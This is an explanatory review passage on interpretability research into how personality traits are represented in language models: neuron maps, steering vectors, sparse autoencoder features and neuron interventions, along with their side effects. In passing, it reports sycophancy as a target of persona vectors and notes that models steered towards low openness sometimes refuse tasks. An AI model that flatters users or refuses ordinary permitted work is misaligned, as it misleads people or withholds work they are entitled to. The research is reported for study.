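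Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, looked for separate meanings in the weights instead. Their method splits a neuron's weight vector into parts, each of which aligns with a small group of related words. When they removed one part from the gate weights, the neuron nearly stopped responding to texts that matched that part, but its response to other texts hardly changed. This is good evidence that different parts of one neuron's weights respond to different content. Some of the contrast comes from the method, however, because they matched each text to the part it aligned with best.

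### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them most, which can be unrepresentative of what the neurons usually do. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000, always in a sentence about a party, and an activation of 2 on one token in 100, mostly in recipes. Over 10,000 tokens, the party activations add up to 10 and the weaker ones to 200. Parties therefore account for only about 5% of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, even though all of its top examples are about parties.

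Avrahamy and colleagues found signs of this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared neuron descriptions based on weights with descriptions that an elaborate procedure produced from top-activating texts, and had a language model judge which better explained why a neuron had responded to a text. The weight-based descriptions did best on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63–69% of the comparisons. These texts are still near the top of the range, so the result provides little evidence about weak activations.

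Negative values can matter too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest values before the non-linear function, around 3.5 to 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered". Its lowest values, around −7, fall mainly on "is" and "are". That model's non-linear function reduces the negative values to almost zero, so they would appear in a map of values from before the function but barely affect the neuron's output. In a Llama model, a neuron's activation can itself be strongly negative, so Avrahamy and colleagues write one description for positive activations and another for negative ones.

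A better approach is to divide the full range of activations into bands and read a random sample of texts from each. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) mentions a method for image models that uses five bands and produces a separate explanation for each. Kopf and colleagues cover part of the range, spreading 1,000 excerpts evenly over the top 1% of activations. For a supposed extraversion neuron, the researcher would report what share of the texts in each band express extraversion and how common each band is in ordinary text. If the share is 80% in the top band and zero in all the others, the label describes only the neuron's rarest responses.

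Even the real text that activates a unit most may fall well short of the unit's maximum. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) constructed artificial inputs to activate 924 units in BERT as strongly as possible. On average, the most activating real word reached only about 3% of the activation those inputs produced. This gap is a weak objection to labels based on text, because the artificial inputs didn't resemble any word and BERT would never receive them in use.

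### Testing a label on new text

A label is a prediction about which texts will activate the neuron, so researchers can test it on held-out texts. The standard automated method dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains, GPT-4 first writes a label describing the texts that activate a neuron most. It then uses only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

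In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected new sentences that fit the description and other sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the sentences that fit the description activated the neuron, and the description fit only 50% of the sentences that activated it. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not in one about shopping on Thursday. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

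The high scores were possible because GPT-4 made its predictions on just ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every text that contains "2001", but five random texts will almost never include one. An extraversion label has the same problem, since five random texts are unlikely to include an extraverted sentence on which the neuron doesn't fire.

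The choice of score for judging how well a description fits a neuron also matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures. They took a correct description and either removed half of the examples it covers or added as many random ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed, including correlation, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates. The AUC and the difference in mean activation failed, mainly because they work badly when a concept is rare.

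The table gives the scores for the neuron from the Bayes example if half the sentences are extraverted and if 1 in 1,000 is. F1 combines the share of extraverted sentences that activate the neuron with the share of its activations that are on extraverted sentences, and is low if either share is low.

| Measure | Half extraverted | 1 in 1,000 extraverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of firings on extraverted sentences | 95% | 1.8% |
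| Difference in firing rate | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUC (fires or not) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correlation (fires or not) | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The AUC and the difference in firing rate don't change with the sizes of the groups, because they compare what happens within each group. They are reasonable scores for a balanced set of trait sentences, but they don't measure how well the label works on ordinary text.

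Automated descriptions have improved since 2023 but are still unreliable. Liu and colleagues found average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 between predicted and actual activations, depending on the model and layer. Avrahamy and colleagues used an easier test, in which a description passes if texts written to match it activate the neuron significantly more than neutral texts do. Their descriptions of parts of neurons passed 58–71% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 46–47% in Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions chosen at random passed 17–25% of the time.

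A label can also work in one language and fail in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied SAE features in Gemma-3-27B whose labels described content they responded to in both English and Russian. In one late layer, the features failed to respond to 7% of English paraphrases and 30% of Serbian translations. The Serbian failure rate was 26% in the Latin alphabet and 35% in Cyrillic, even though the words were identical. The labels did not indicate where they would fail. A label tested only on English trait sentences should therefore specify English.

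To test the label "extraversion neuron", a researcher would need new extraverted sentences and a large random sample of ordinary text, including news, fiction, code and conversation. The first set shows how often the neuron fires on extraverted text. Judges who don't know the activations decide which texts in the random sample express extraversion. If the neuron behaves as in the Bayes example, it will fire on about 500 of 10,000 ordinary sentences, and about nine of those 500 will be extraverted. Reading the rest may suggest a better label, which the researcher can then test on a fresh sample.

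## Would a trait be found in single neurons at all?

If the neurons that respond to extraverted sentences also respond to recipes and French verbs, there may be no neuron that responds only to extraversion. A model could instead represent the trait in the combined activity of hundreds of neurons, with each neuron's activation changing only slightly. In that case, no single neuron would stand out on the map, even if the sentences were perfectly matched.

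### More concepts than neurons

A representation is distributed when many units each carry a little of the information about a concept. Superposition is one reason to expect this in language models. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) describes superposition as a model having far more concepts to represent than neurons, which forces each neuron to help represent several concepts.

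A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. We could draw more than 100,000 random directions before expecting any pair to have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. If each direction stands for a concept, the space can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, though reading one picks up a little interference from the others. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for text, since a given concept, such as recipes or French verbs, is irrelevant to most sentences.

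In such an arrangement, nearly every concept involves many neurons. We should also expect neurons to be polysemantic, because each one takes part in many concepts.

### A trait that moves every neuron by 0.2

Suppose extraverted sentences shift a layer's activity by 4 units along a direction spread equally over 400 neurons. Each neuron also varies randomly from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 1. A direction of length 1 gives each neuron a weight of 1/√400, or 0.05, so each neuron moves by only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. To measure the whole direction, the researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which is called projecting onto the direction:

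$$\text{shift} = 400 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 4, \qquad \text{noise} = \sqrt{400 \times 0.05^2} = 1$$

Cohen's *d* is therefore 0.2 for any single neuron and 4 for the direction. If we pick an extraverted and an introverted sentence at random, the extraverted one activates a single neuron more strongly 56% of the time and has a higher projection onto the direction 99.8% of the time.

A map of single neurons would hide this. On a colour scale that ends at ±3, a shift of 0.2 is a faint tint. With 20 sentences in each set, a list of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in a model the size of Llama-3-8B would include only about five of the 400 neurons. With 5,000 in each set, the researcher could show that all 400 respond to the difference between the sets, but their cells on the map would still be pale. A blank map is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't represent the trait.

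The example assumes that the neurons' random variation is independent, which makes the direction look better at separating the two sets. If every pair of the 400 neurons had a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the projection would rise from 1 to about 2.2, and the two sets would be 1.8 standard deviations apart instead of 4.

The researcher also has to estimate the direction, usually by taking the difference in means for every neuron in the layer, including the 13,936 that have nothing to do with the trait. With 200 sentences on each side, noise from those neurons would dominate the estimate. It would separate the sentences used to compute it by more than 12 standard deviations but new sentences by only about 1.3, so double dipping is an even bigger danger with directions than with single neurons. With 5,000 sentences on each side, the separation on new sentences would be about 3.4 standard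 deviations.

The openness difference that Zheng and colleagues measured is also distributed across neurons, but it was large enough in single neurons that a map would show thousands of bright cells, compared with none in this example.

### Why an MLP neuron is still a natural unit

There is more reason to examine a single MLP neuron than a random combination of neurons, because the model applies a non-linear gate function, σ, to each neuron separately. Treating concepts only as directions would miss this difference. Suppose two neurons have values of 3 and −3 before σ is applied. The function turns these into 2.86 and −0.14, which nearly shuts off the second neuron. If we instead rotated the two values by 45 degrees, applied σ and rotated back, we would get 2.96 and −2.96. The model's computation therefore depends on which combinations of inputs are its neurons.

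Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages concepts to line up with single units. This alignment isn't guaranteed, since some neurons are polysemantic.

Residual-stream coordinates are a mostly arbitrary choice of axes. Layers read the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so we could rotate all 4,096 coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with different numbers in its coordinates but exactly the same output. The coordinates are not fully interchangeable in trained models, since massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates of LLaMA2-7B. But treating the cells of a residual-stream map as meaningful parts requires a stronger argument than doing so for a map of MLP neurons.

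### A few hundred neurons for "is" and "are"

The best recent evidence for looking at neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They gave the model "The parents" or "The parent" and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is" as the next word. Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

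For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the preference. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages. If the chosen neurons produce the preference, it should remain in the first test and disappear in the second.

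About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and with about 200 the results on both tests were nearly perfect. The study counts a neuron again at each token position, so the second figure represents at most about 200 different neurons. Sparse autoencoder features did no better for the same number of units. When the researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, they needed roughly 100 times as many, as expected from the argument about privileged bases. Earlier comparisons had treated those output coordinates as "neurons", which made neurons look worse than they are.

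In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So a single neuron can strongly affect the answer, even when the question takes two steps of reasoning.

Personality differs from these tasks in ways that make the same success less likely. Verb agreement depends on one word and shows up in one word, so researchers can trace a single preference back through the network. Extraversion shows up over whole conversations, in choices of topic, tone and length, and no single token determines whether a reply is extraverted. Pairs of trait sentences also differ in many ways besides the trait, while "The parent" and "The parents" differ almost only in number. And since nearly every English sentence requires agreement, neurons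 dedicated to it would be far more useful during training than neurons dedicated to a trait.

A researcher could get around the first difficulty by having the model answer a questionnaire item with one word and tracing that word. This might well yield a small set of neurons, but they could be neurons for answering questionnaires. Arora and colleagues met a similar problem when they studied what a model infers about its user. In their dataset, the user mentioned, for example, lifting heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the gender field of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. Some of the neurons they found had fitting descriptions, such as gender markers. But they call the dataset relatively contrived because it forces the model to state its inference. They also note that the model does not keep such inferences at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to read.

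### Directions for traits

Most recent work on personality looks for directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. The best-known examples are persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for behaviours such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Researchers can monitor a model by projecting its activations onto the vector, or steer it by adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A later study used the same procedure for the Big Five and made ten vectors, one for each end of each trait.

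Steering with such vectors can work well. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, they generated 500 first-person statements expressing it and 500 expressing its opposite, then computed the difference in means for every layer. In open-ended answers, the best vectors outperformed an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. In 13 models, combining vectors with prompting worked better than either alone. The effect grew almost in proportion to the strength of the intervention, as we would expect if the trait is roughly a direction.

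*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* used descriptions and Big Five scores of 406 fictional characters to find trait directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions detected traits well and reliably changed forced-choice answers, but had limited influence on open-ended text. Blas and colleagues, who had better results, argue that earlier studies tried too narrow a range of steering strengths, which could explain some of the difference. Their scoring may also have helped, because the classifier that judged answers during their search for the best strength was trained on the same statements as the vectors. If the statements for high extraversion were cheerful, a vector for cheerfulness would have scored well as extraversion.

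Steering the models with a vector named after one Big Five trait also changed the others, but in patterns that did not match those seen in people. People's traits tend to vary together in two groups, with agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism in one and extraversion and openness in the other.

The clearest example of overlap between traits involves AI agents. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference in a Qwen model, and tested them in 1,800 runs of agent tasks. All five vectors mainly changed how often the model acted independently instead of asking the user. Even the deference vector made it ask less. But the measures exaggerate this overlap. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user and as deferential if it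 asked at least once, so the two scores were always opposites.

Yap also found that a direction can carry information about a trait without having the expected effect. Probes predicted risk calibration and tool use about equally well, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792. The tool-use vector increased the model's tool use, but the risk vector only suppressed the model's activity. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017.

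### Sparse autoencoder features for the Big Five

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by giving each concept its own unit, called a feature. Zhang and colleagues searched for personality trait features in every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They first selected features that were active on many more sentences from one end of a trait than from the other. They then boosted and suppressed each candidate while the model answered six questions about the trait, and judged whether the answers changed in the expected direction.

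Most candidates failed this second step. Three psychologists reviewed 723 of them and accepted 138, or 19%. One failure was a feature in layer 23 that was active on 88.4% of conscientious sentences and 9.6% of careless ones. It was a better detector than the conscientiousness feature they finally chose, which was active on 69% and 6%. But applying it at any strength hardly changed the model's answers. Someone choosing between the two features from an activation map would have picked the one that was less useful for changing the model's behaviour.

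Zhang and colleagues used the five features from the paraphrase test described earlier, one per trait. They boosted and suppressed each feature while the model took TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test, and did the same with difference-in-means vectors from the same layers. The scores are the share of valid answers that were high-trait options.

| Trait | No steering | Feature: boosted / suppressed | Mean-difference vector: added / subtracted |
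| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.14 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.93 / 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.35 |

Every feature moved its trait in the right direction, though the effect on openness was tiny. The vectors had larger effects than the features on agreeableness and openness, but adding the extraversion vector made the model less extraverted. With the neuroticism vector, only 14% to 28% of the model's answers were valid. The comparison favours the features because the researchers chose each layer for its feature and then used the same layer for the vector. It would be fairer to choose the best layer for each method separately, as Blas and colleagues did.

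Zhang and colleagues also report that steering changed other abilities in ways that fit human psychology. With the extraversion feature boosted, the model scored higher on expressive skill and lower on goal regulation. Some of these results rest on very few questions. For example, the rise in artistic skill from 0.62 to 0.77 matches a change from 8 to 10 correct answers out of 13.

Courtis and Hu used the same model but only its nineteenth layer, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features. They had the model write 12,000 social media updates at different levels of each trait, compared the high and low ends, and steered with several features at once. They then searched for the number and strength of features that best expressed the trait without damaging general performance.

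Extraversion needed the fewest features, nine to boost and four to suppress, while conscientiousness needed 18 and 21. For openness, the search selected 25 features to boost, the top of its initial range, so the best number may be higher. Courtis and Hu suggest that the model encodes extraversion more compactly than other traits. That is possible, but the counts come from one layer and depend on the search's scoring method, which measured how similar the text was to a few reference passages.

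Judges then compared steered with unsteered texts in trials of 20 pairs. A trial counted as correct if they picked the steered text as higher in the trait in more than 80% of the pairs, which would almost never happen by guessing.

| Trait | Trials correct, language-model judges | Trials correct, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
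| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

The judges compared each pair only on the trait the researchers were trying to change, so features that made the text both more conscientious and more anxious would have passed this test. The topic of the text could also have influenced the judges. In a sample text with conscientiousness turned up, the writer drinks coffee over spreadsheets, and an office topic alone might make a writer seem conscientious.

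### Which layers, and which parts of them

A researcher can also look for the layers that distinguish a trait, without identifying individual units. Cintas and colleagues did this for 14 personas, including high levels of the Big Five traits, in three models. They found the largest differences in the final third of the layers. This finding rests partly on raw distances, which exaggerate the trend because the residual stream can grow as each layer adds to it. In Llama-3-8B, the distance for agreeableness rose from 0.4 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31, while the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate regardless of scale, rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

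They then searched the last layer for the residual-stream coordinates that best marked each persona. The five personality traits shared 312 of the 4,096 coordinates, and each also had between 62 and 209 that none of the others had. This might suggest that each trait is represented in its own small part of the layer.

When the method had to tell high from low agreeableness, 99.7% of the statements it selected were high, but only 42% were correct when it had to tell agreeableness from the other four traits. In this second task, the figures for conscientiousness, openness and extraversion were between 47% and 57%, and only neuroticism was much higher, at 90%. The selected coordinates therefore seem to carry much more information about whether a statement fits a persona than about which trait it expresses. The study did not change any activations, so it provides no evidence that the model uses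 these coordinates.

### Empathy and the missing 97%

Even a direction that steers a trait may have little to do with how a model normally expresses it. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, tested this for three parts of empathy: expressing warmth, showing understanding, and asking about the other person's experience. For each part, they took 100 replies high in it and 100 low in it, all written to people seeking support online, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. Adding these vectors in layer 15 raised the intended part in all three models they tried.

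The effects were not limited to the target trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for asking questions raised the question-asking score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered warmth by 0.225, possibly because a reply with more questions has less room for sympathy.

Next, they gave the models personas such as "cynical person" or "engineer" and measured how the activations shifted. The three empathy directions together accounted for only 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared size of that shift.

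The 3% share is about 40 times what chance would give, since three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.07% on average. An engineer persona also changes vocabulary and subject matter, which even a perfect empathy direction should not capture. The researchers also built the directions from the last token of each reply but averaged the persona activations over the whole reply, which may have lowered the share.

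A more direct comparison supports their conclusion. The cynical persona lowered the warmth score by as much as 0.74, while no persona changed the cosine between the model's activations and the warmth direction by more than 0.055. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved the score and the cosine together. Personas therefore seem to change warmth mostly through something other than the warmth direction. Steering with a Big Five vector might likewise make a model more extraverted, even if that vector isn't what makes the model extraverted when a prompt asks for an extravert.

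### What a different unit solves

The table compares the three alternatives on the problems that affect maps of single neurons.

| Problem | Directions | SAE features | Whole layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trait is spread thinly over many neurons | Solved, given enough sentences | Solved only if the autoencoder has learned a feature for the trait | Solved |
| Searching many units finds some by chance | Small problem with one direction per layer | Worse: one layer can have 32,768 features, compared with 14,336 neurons | Small problem with 32 layers |
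| Using the same sentences to choose and to test | Worse, because every unit in the layer gets a fitted weight | Remains | Remains if the comparison is fitted to the labels |
| Topic, tone or wording explains the difference | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Unrelated text also activates the unit | Remains | Probably smaller, but needs testing | Remains |
| Which part of the model is involved | A layer, but no particular neurons | A unit of a second network | A range of layers |

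Directions and features are both hard to verify by reading examples. In BERT, the sentences that most activated random directions looked as meaningful as those that most activated single coordinates. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also produced features that were easy to describe.

A difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets, so it also includes any confounds. Blas and colleagues, for example, trained probes to use a model's activations to tell a trait from its opposite. In one version of their method, they asked the model whether a statement described it and filled in the answer as "Yes" or "No". These probes classified held-out examples perfectly in every model and layer. Probes that used activations from the statements alone did so in only 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the words "Yes" and "No".

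Ha and colleagues measured how much the directions change when the compared replies are better matched. In their original data, replies that scored high on one part of empathy also tended to differ from low-scoring replies on the other two. They built new sets for Llama in which the high and low replies had the same mix of scores on the other parts. The cosine between the directions for warmth and understanding went from −0.40 to −0.12, and the cosine between those for questions and understanding went from −0.41 to −0.14. Steering still worked about as well. Most of the apparent opposition between these parts of empathy may therefore have come from the choice of examples, although they checked only one model and one random draw of replies.

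## Does changing the marked neurons change the personality the model shows?

A researcher with a map of "extraversion neurons" can raise those neurons' activations while the model runs and check whether its answers become more sociable. This intervention tests whether the neurons affect what the model writes, which a map alone can't show. Deng and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Harada and Hamada have each tried such interventions for the Big Five traits, mainly in Llama-3-8B, and all three teams changed the model's output roughly as intended. It is harder to show that these are the neurons the model normally uses to express a trait.

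### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

A personality prompt shifts thousands of activations at once, but later layers may depend on only a few of them. Each neuron's activation multiplies a fixed vector. If that vector is very short, or points in a direction that later layers ignore, changing the neuron can have little or no effect on the output, even if its activation perfectly separates extraverted from introverted sentences.

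Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested how much the neurons that carry information differ from the neurons the model uses. They studied grammatical properties, such as the tense of English verbs and the gender of Spanish words, in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector. They ranked the coordinates for each property in three ways, two using probes and one using the difference in average values, for example between masculine and feminine words. They then changed the top-ranked coordinates and looked at which word the model predicted. For a change of tense, turning "makes" into "made" counted as a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" did not.

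Surprisingly, zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase errors in most tests. When errors did appear, they were mostly common words such as "and" or stray punctuation.

Moving the coordinates towards the average for the opposite value worked much better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 coordinates gave the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of predictions and errors of any kind in 49%. Zeroing 50 coordinates from the same ranking reduced these figures to 0% and 1%. Whether a neuron looks important can therefore depend on the intervention.

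The ranking that worked best for probes on small sets of coordinates was not the best for changing the output. In layer 12, it changed Spanish gender in 16% of predictions with 110 coordinates, while ranking by difference in averages changed it in 35% with 60. Part of that advantage comes from the test itself, because the intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to its difference in averages. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

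The study also repeated the intervention on coordinates in random order and in reverse order, starting with the lowest-ranked. The random sets occasionally caused a few errors, and the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect. The personality studies lack such a comparison.

### Boosting tens of thousands of neurons

Deng and colleagues call their method NPTI, for neuron-based personality trait induction. They select neurons with their 10-point rule for firing rates, using 180,000 questions in all. To make the model more extraverted, they then change two sets of neurons at every token. Neurons that fire more in introverted answers may not rise above zero, and neurons that fire more in extraverted answers get a boost:

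$$a' = a + \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\delta), \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's gate value, *δ* is its difference in firing rate, and *a*₉₅ is the level it normally exceeds on only 5% of tokens. The strength *γ* is 1.4 for Llama-3-8B. To make the model more introverted, the researchers swap the two sets.

These boosts are large. A neuron that barely passes the threshold, with a difference of 10 points, gets a boost of 0.53 times *a*₉₅, and one with a difference of 40 points gets 1.29 times *a*₉₅. Above about 24 points, the boost alone is bigger than *a*₉₅, so for most of the answer the neuron is at a level it normally reaches on one token in 20.

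The method also changes only the gate, so on tokens where a neuron's second factor is negative, raising the gate value pushes the output the opposite way.

Zheng and colleagues selected an average of 21,223 neurons for the high end of a trait and 22,140 for the low end. Every intervention changes both sets, so it affects about 43,000 neurons on average, or 9.5% of the model's total. For openness, it affects about 60,000, or 13%.

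Deng and colleagues tested the result on about 90 new questions per trait, built from a separate dataset of social situations. ChatGPT rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 1 to 5. Wei and colleagues explain in their follow-up study that the final score is the rating under high-trait steering plus six, minus the rating under low-trait steering. An intervention with no effect therefore scores 6, and a perfect one scores 10.

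| Trait | NPTI | Prompt with one adjective | Prompt with a detailed description | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.87 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.66 |
| Average | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.61 |

On average, changing the neurons (NPTI) worked as well as a detailed prompt and nearly as well as fine-tuning (further training on answers written in character). Five human judges who ranked answers from five methods also found little difference. NPTI had an average rank of 2.27, the detailed prompt 2.32 and fine-tuning 2.37, where lower is better. In a later comparison of four methods by Wei and colleagues, human judges preferred the detailed prompt, which had an average rank of 2.42, to NPTI, which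 had 2.62.

### The best case for these neurons

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain a score of 9.43. Random damage would make answers less coherent, but it wouldn't make them more agreeable when the researchers boost one set of neurons and less agreeable when they boost the other. The effect also appears on questions that weren't used to choose the neurons, and in other models. Wei and colleagues measured average scores of 9.83 for NPTI in Qwen3-8B and 9.55 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Deng and colleagues found weaker effects in Mistral-7B, with scores between 7.18 and 9.29.

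In some of the examples, steering changed the model's choices as well as its tone. Asked to choose between a new adventure activity and a family trip, a model steered to be open and unconscientious cancelled the trip. The same model, given a prompt describing those traits instead, kept to the family plans.

Deng and colleagues also argue that NPTI combines traits better than a prompt does. They say that in their main example, a prompt for an extraverted and neurotic person produces an answer that shows mostly extraversion and leaves out neuroticism. But that answer does express anxiety, including a worry about having the courage to speak and the stage direction "hyperventilates".

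Some of the selected neurons may be neurons for folksy or excited writing rather than for personality traits. In some of the NPTI answers that Wei and colleagues print, the agreeable model drops the final "g" from its verbs, as in "walkin'" and "gettin'", and the extraverted one writes strings of capital letters. ChatGPT could have taken a folksy tone as a sign of warmth. The separate fluency rating would not have revealed the problem, because ChatGPT was instructed to ignore informal language when rating fluency.

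The results also don't isolate the effect of any single neuron. The paper gives neuron 12,975 in layer 15, the one in the histogram, as an example of a neuron "controlling" agreeableness, but it reports no experiment that changes only this neuron. In its experiments on agreeableness and neuroticism, changing one layer at a time never matched the effect of changing all the layers.

Middle layers had the most influence in those tests, even though the selected neurons are concentrated in deeper layers. A map of where the most neurons passed the threshold would therefore point to the wrong layers for an intervention.

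There was also no natural boundary between personality neurons and the rest. As the researchers lowered the threshold and changed more neurons, the trait score kept gradually rising while fluency fell. They chose a threshold of 10 points as a compromise between trait score and fluency.

### The cost in mathematics

If the selected neurons were specific to personality, changing them should not affect unrelated abilities. Zheng and colleagues reran NPTI and measured Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 75.4% of them without intervention. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for NPTI and for DPN-LE, the researchers' own method.

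| Trait | NPTI: high / low | DPN-LE: high / low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | −17.6 / −66.0 | −15.6 / −5.0 |
| Conscientiousness | −5.2 / −29.3 | −5.4 / −1.7 |
| Extraversion | −14.6 / −60.3 | −6.0 / −13.2 |
| Agreeableness | −15.1 / −33.2 | −5.8 / +1.1 |
| Neuroticism | −27.6 / −15.1 | −18.8 / −7.0 |
| Average | −16.0 / −40.8 | −10.3 / −5.1 |

The model solved only about 9% of the problems with the low-openness intervention. NPTI lowered scores on factual questions much less, by an average of 5 to 6 points on the TriviaQA benchmark.

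The original study, by Deng and colleagues, found smaller losses, with a drop of at most 4.1 points on GSM8K for the same model. Their largest loss on any benchmark was 7 points, on common-sense questions with neuroticism turned up. Wei and colleagues, who use almost the same intervention but choose neurons separately by topic, report accuracies between 69.3% and 79.8%, compared with 78.8% without steering. Different prompts or different rules for reading the final answer may explain part of the disagreement.

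A model's GSM8K score could fall because it refuses to answer, even if it is no worse at mathematics. Wei and colleagues note that a model steered towards low openness sometimes refuses to take part in a task, as a closed-minded person might. NPTI's losses fit this explanation. For every trait, the score fell more at the end that is less like a helpful assistant: low openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and high neuroticism. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many neurons serve both personality and general knowledge. That is likely, but reading the wrong answers would test this better than counting them.

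### Changing 1,400 neurons instead

DPN-LE's stricter selection rule leaves about 1,400 neurons per trait in layers 12 to 31. The intervention adds a multiple of each selected neuron's difference in means to its activation:

$$a_j' = a_j \pm \gamma\,\Delta_j$$

The difference in means, Δ_j, is positive for neurons that are more active on high-trait prompts and negative for the others. Adding Δ_j to the neuron's activation, *a_j*, makes the model express more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the model express less. Because *a_j* is the full activation, not just the gate, each change moves the output in a predictable direction.

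The method scored 9.11 on the same scale as NPTI, with about 3% as many neurons. But this figure uses the best strength for each trait and direction, from 0.8 to 1.5, and the researchers appear to have chosen these strengths using the test questions. They measured the losses in mathematics with the strength *γ* fixed at 0.8, where the average trait score is 8.02. That is halfway from no effect to a perfect score, compared with 86% for NPTI. Some of the improvement in the table therefore comes from changing the personality less. A fair comparison would measure the losses with both methods set to the same trait score.

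The experiments that varied the number of neurons are more informative. With *γ* at 1, changing the top 0.1% of neurons in each layer, fewer than 300 in total, gave a score of 7.55. Changing the usual 0.5% gave 8.59, and changing 3%, or about 8,600 neurons, gave 8.68. Going from 0.5% to 3% also lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78 out of 10. So changing a fairly small set of neurons can produce most of the effect. But the comparison favors this small set, because the neurons with the largest differences also receive the largest changes.

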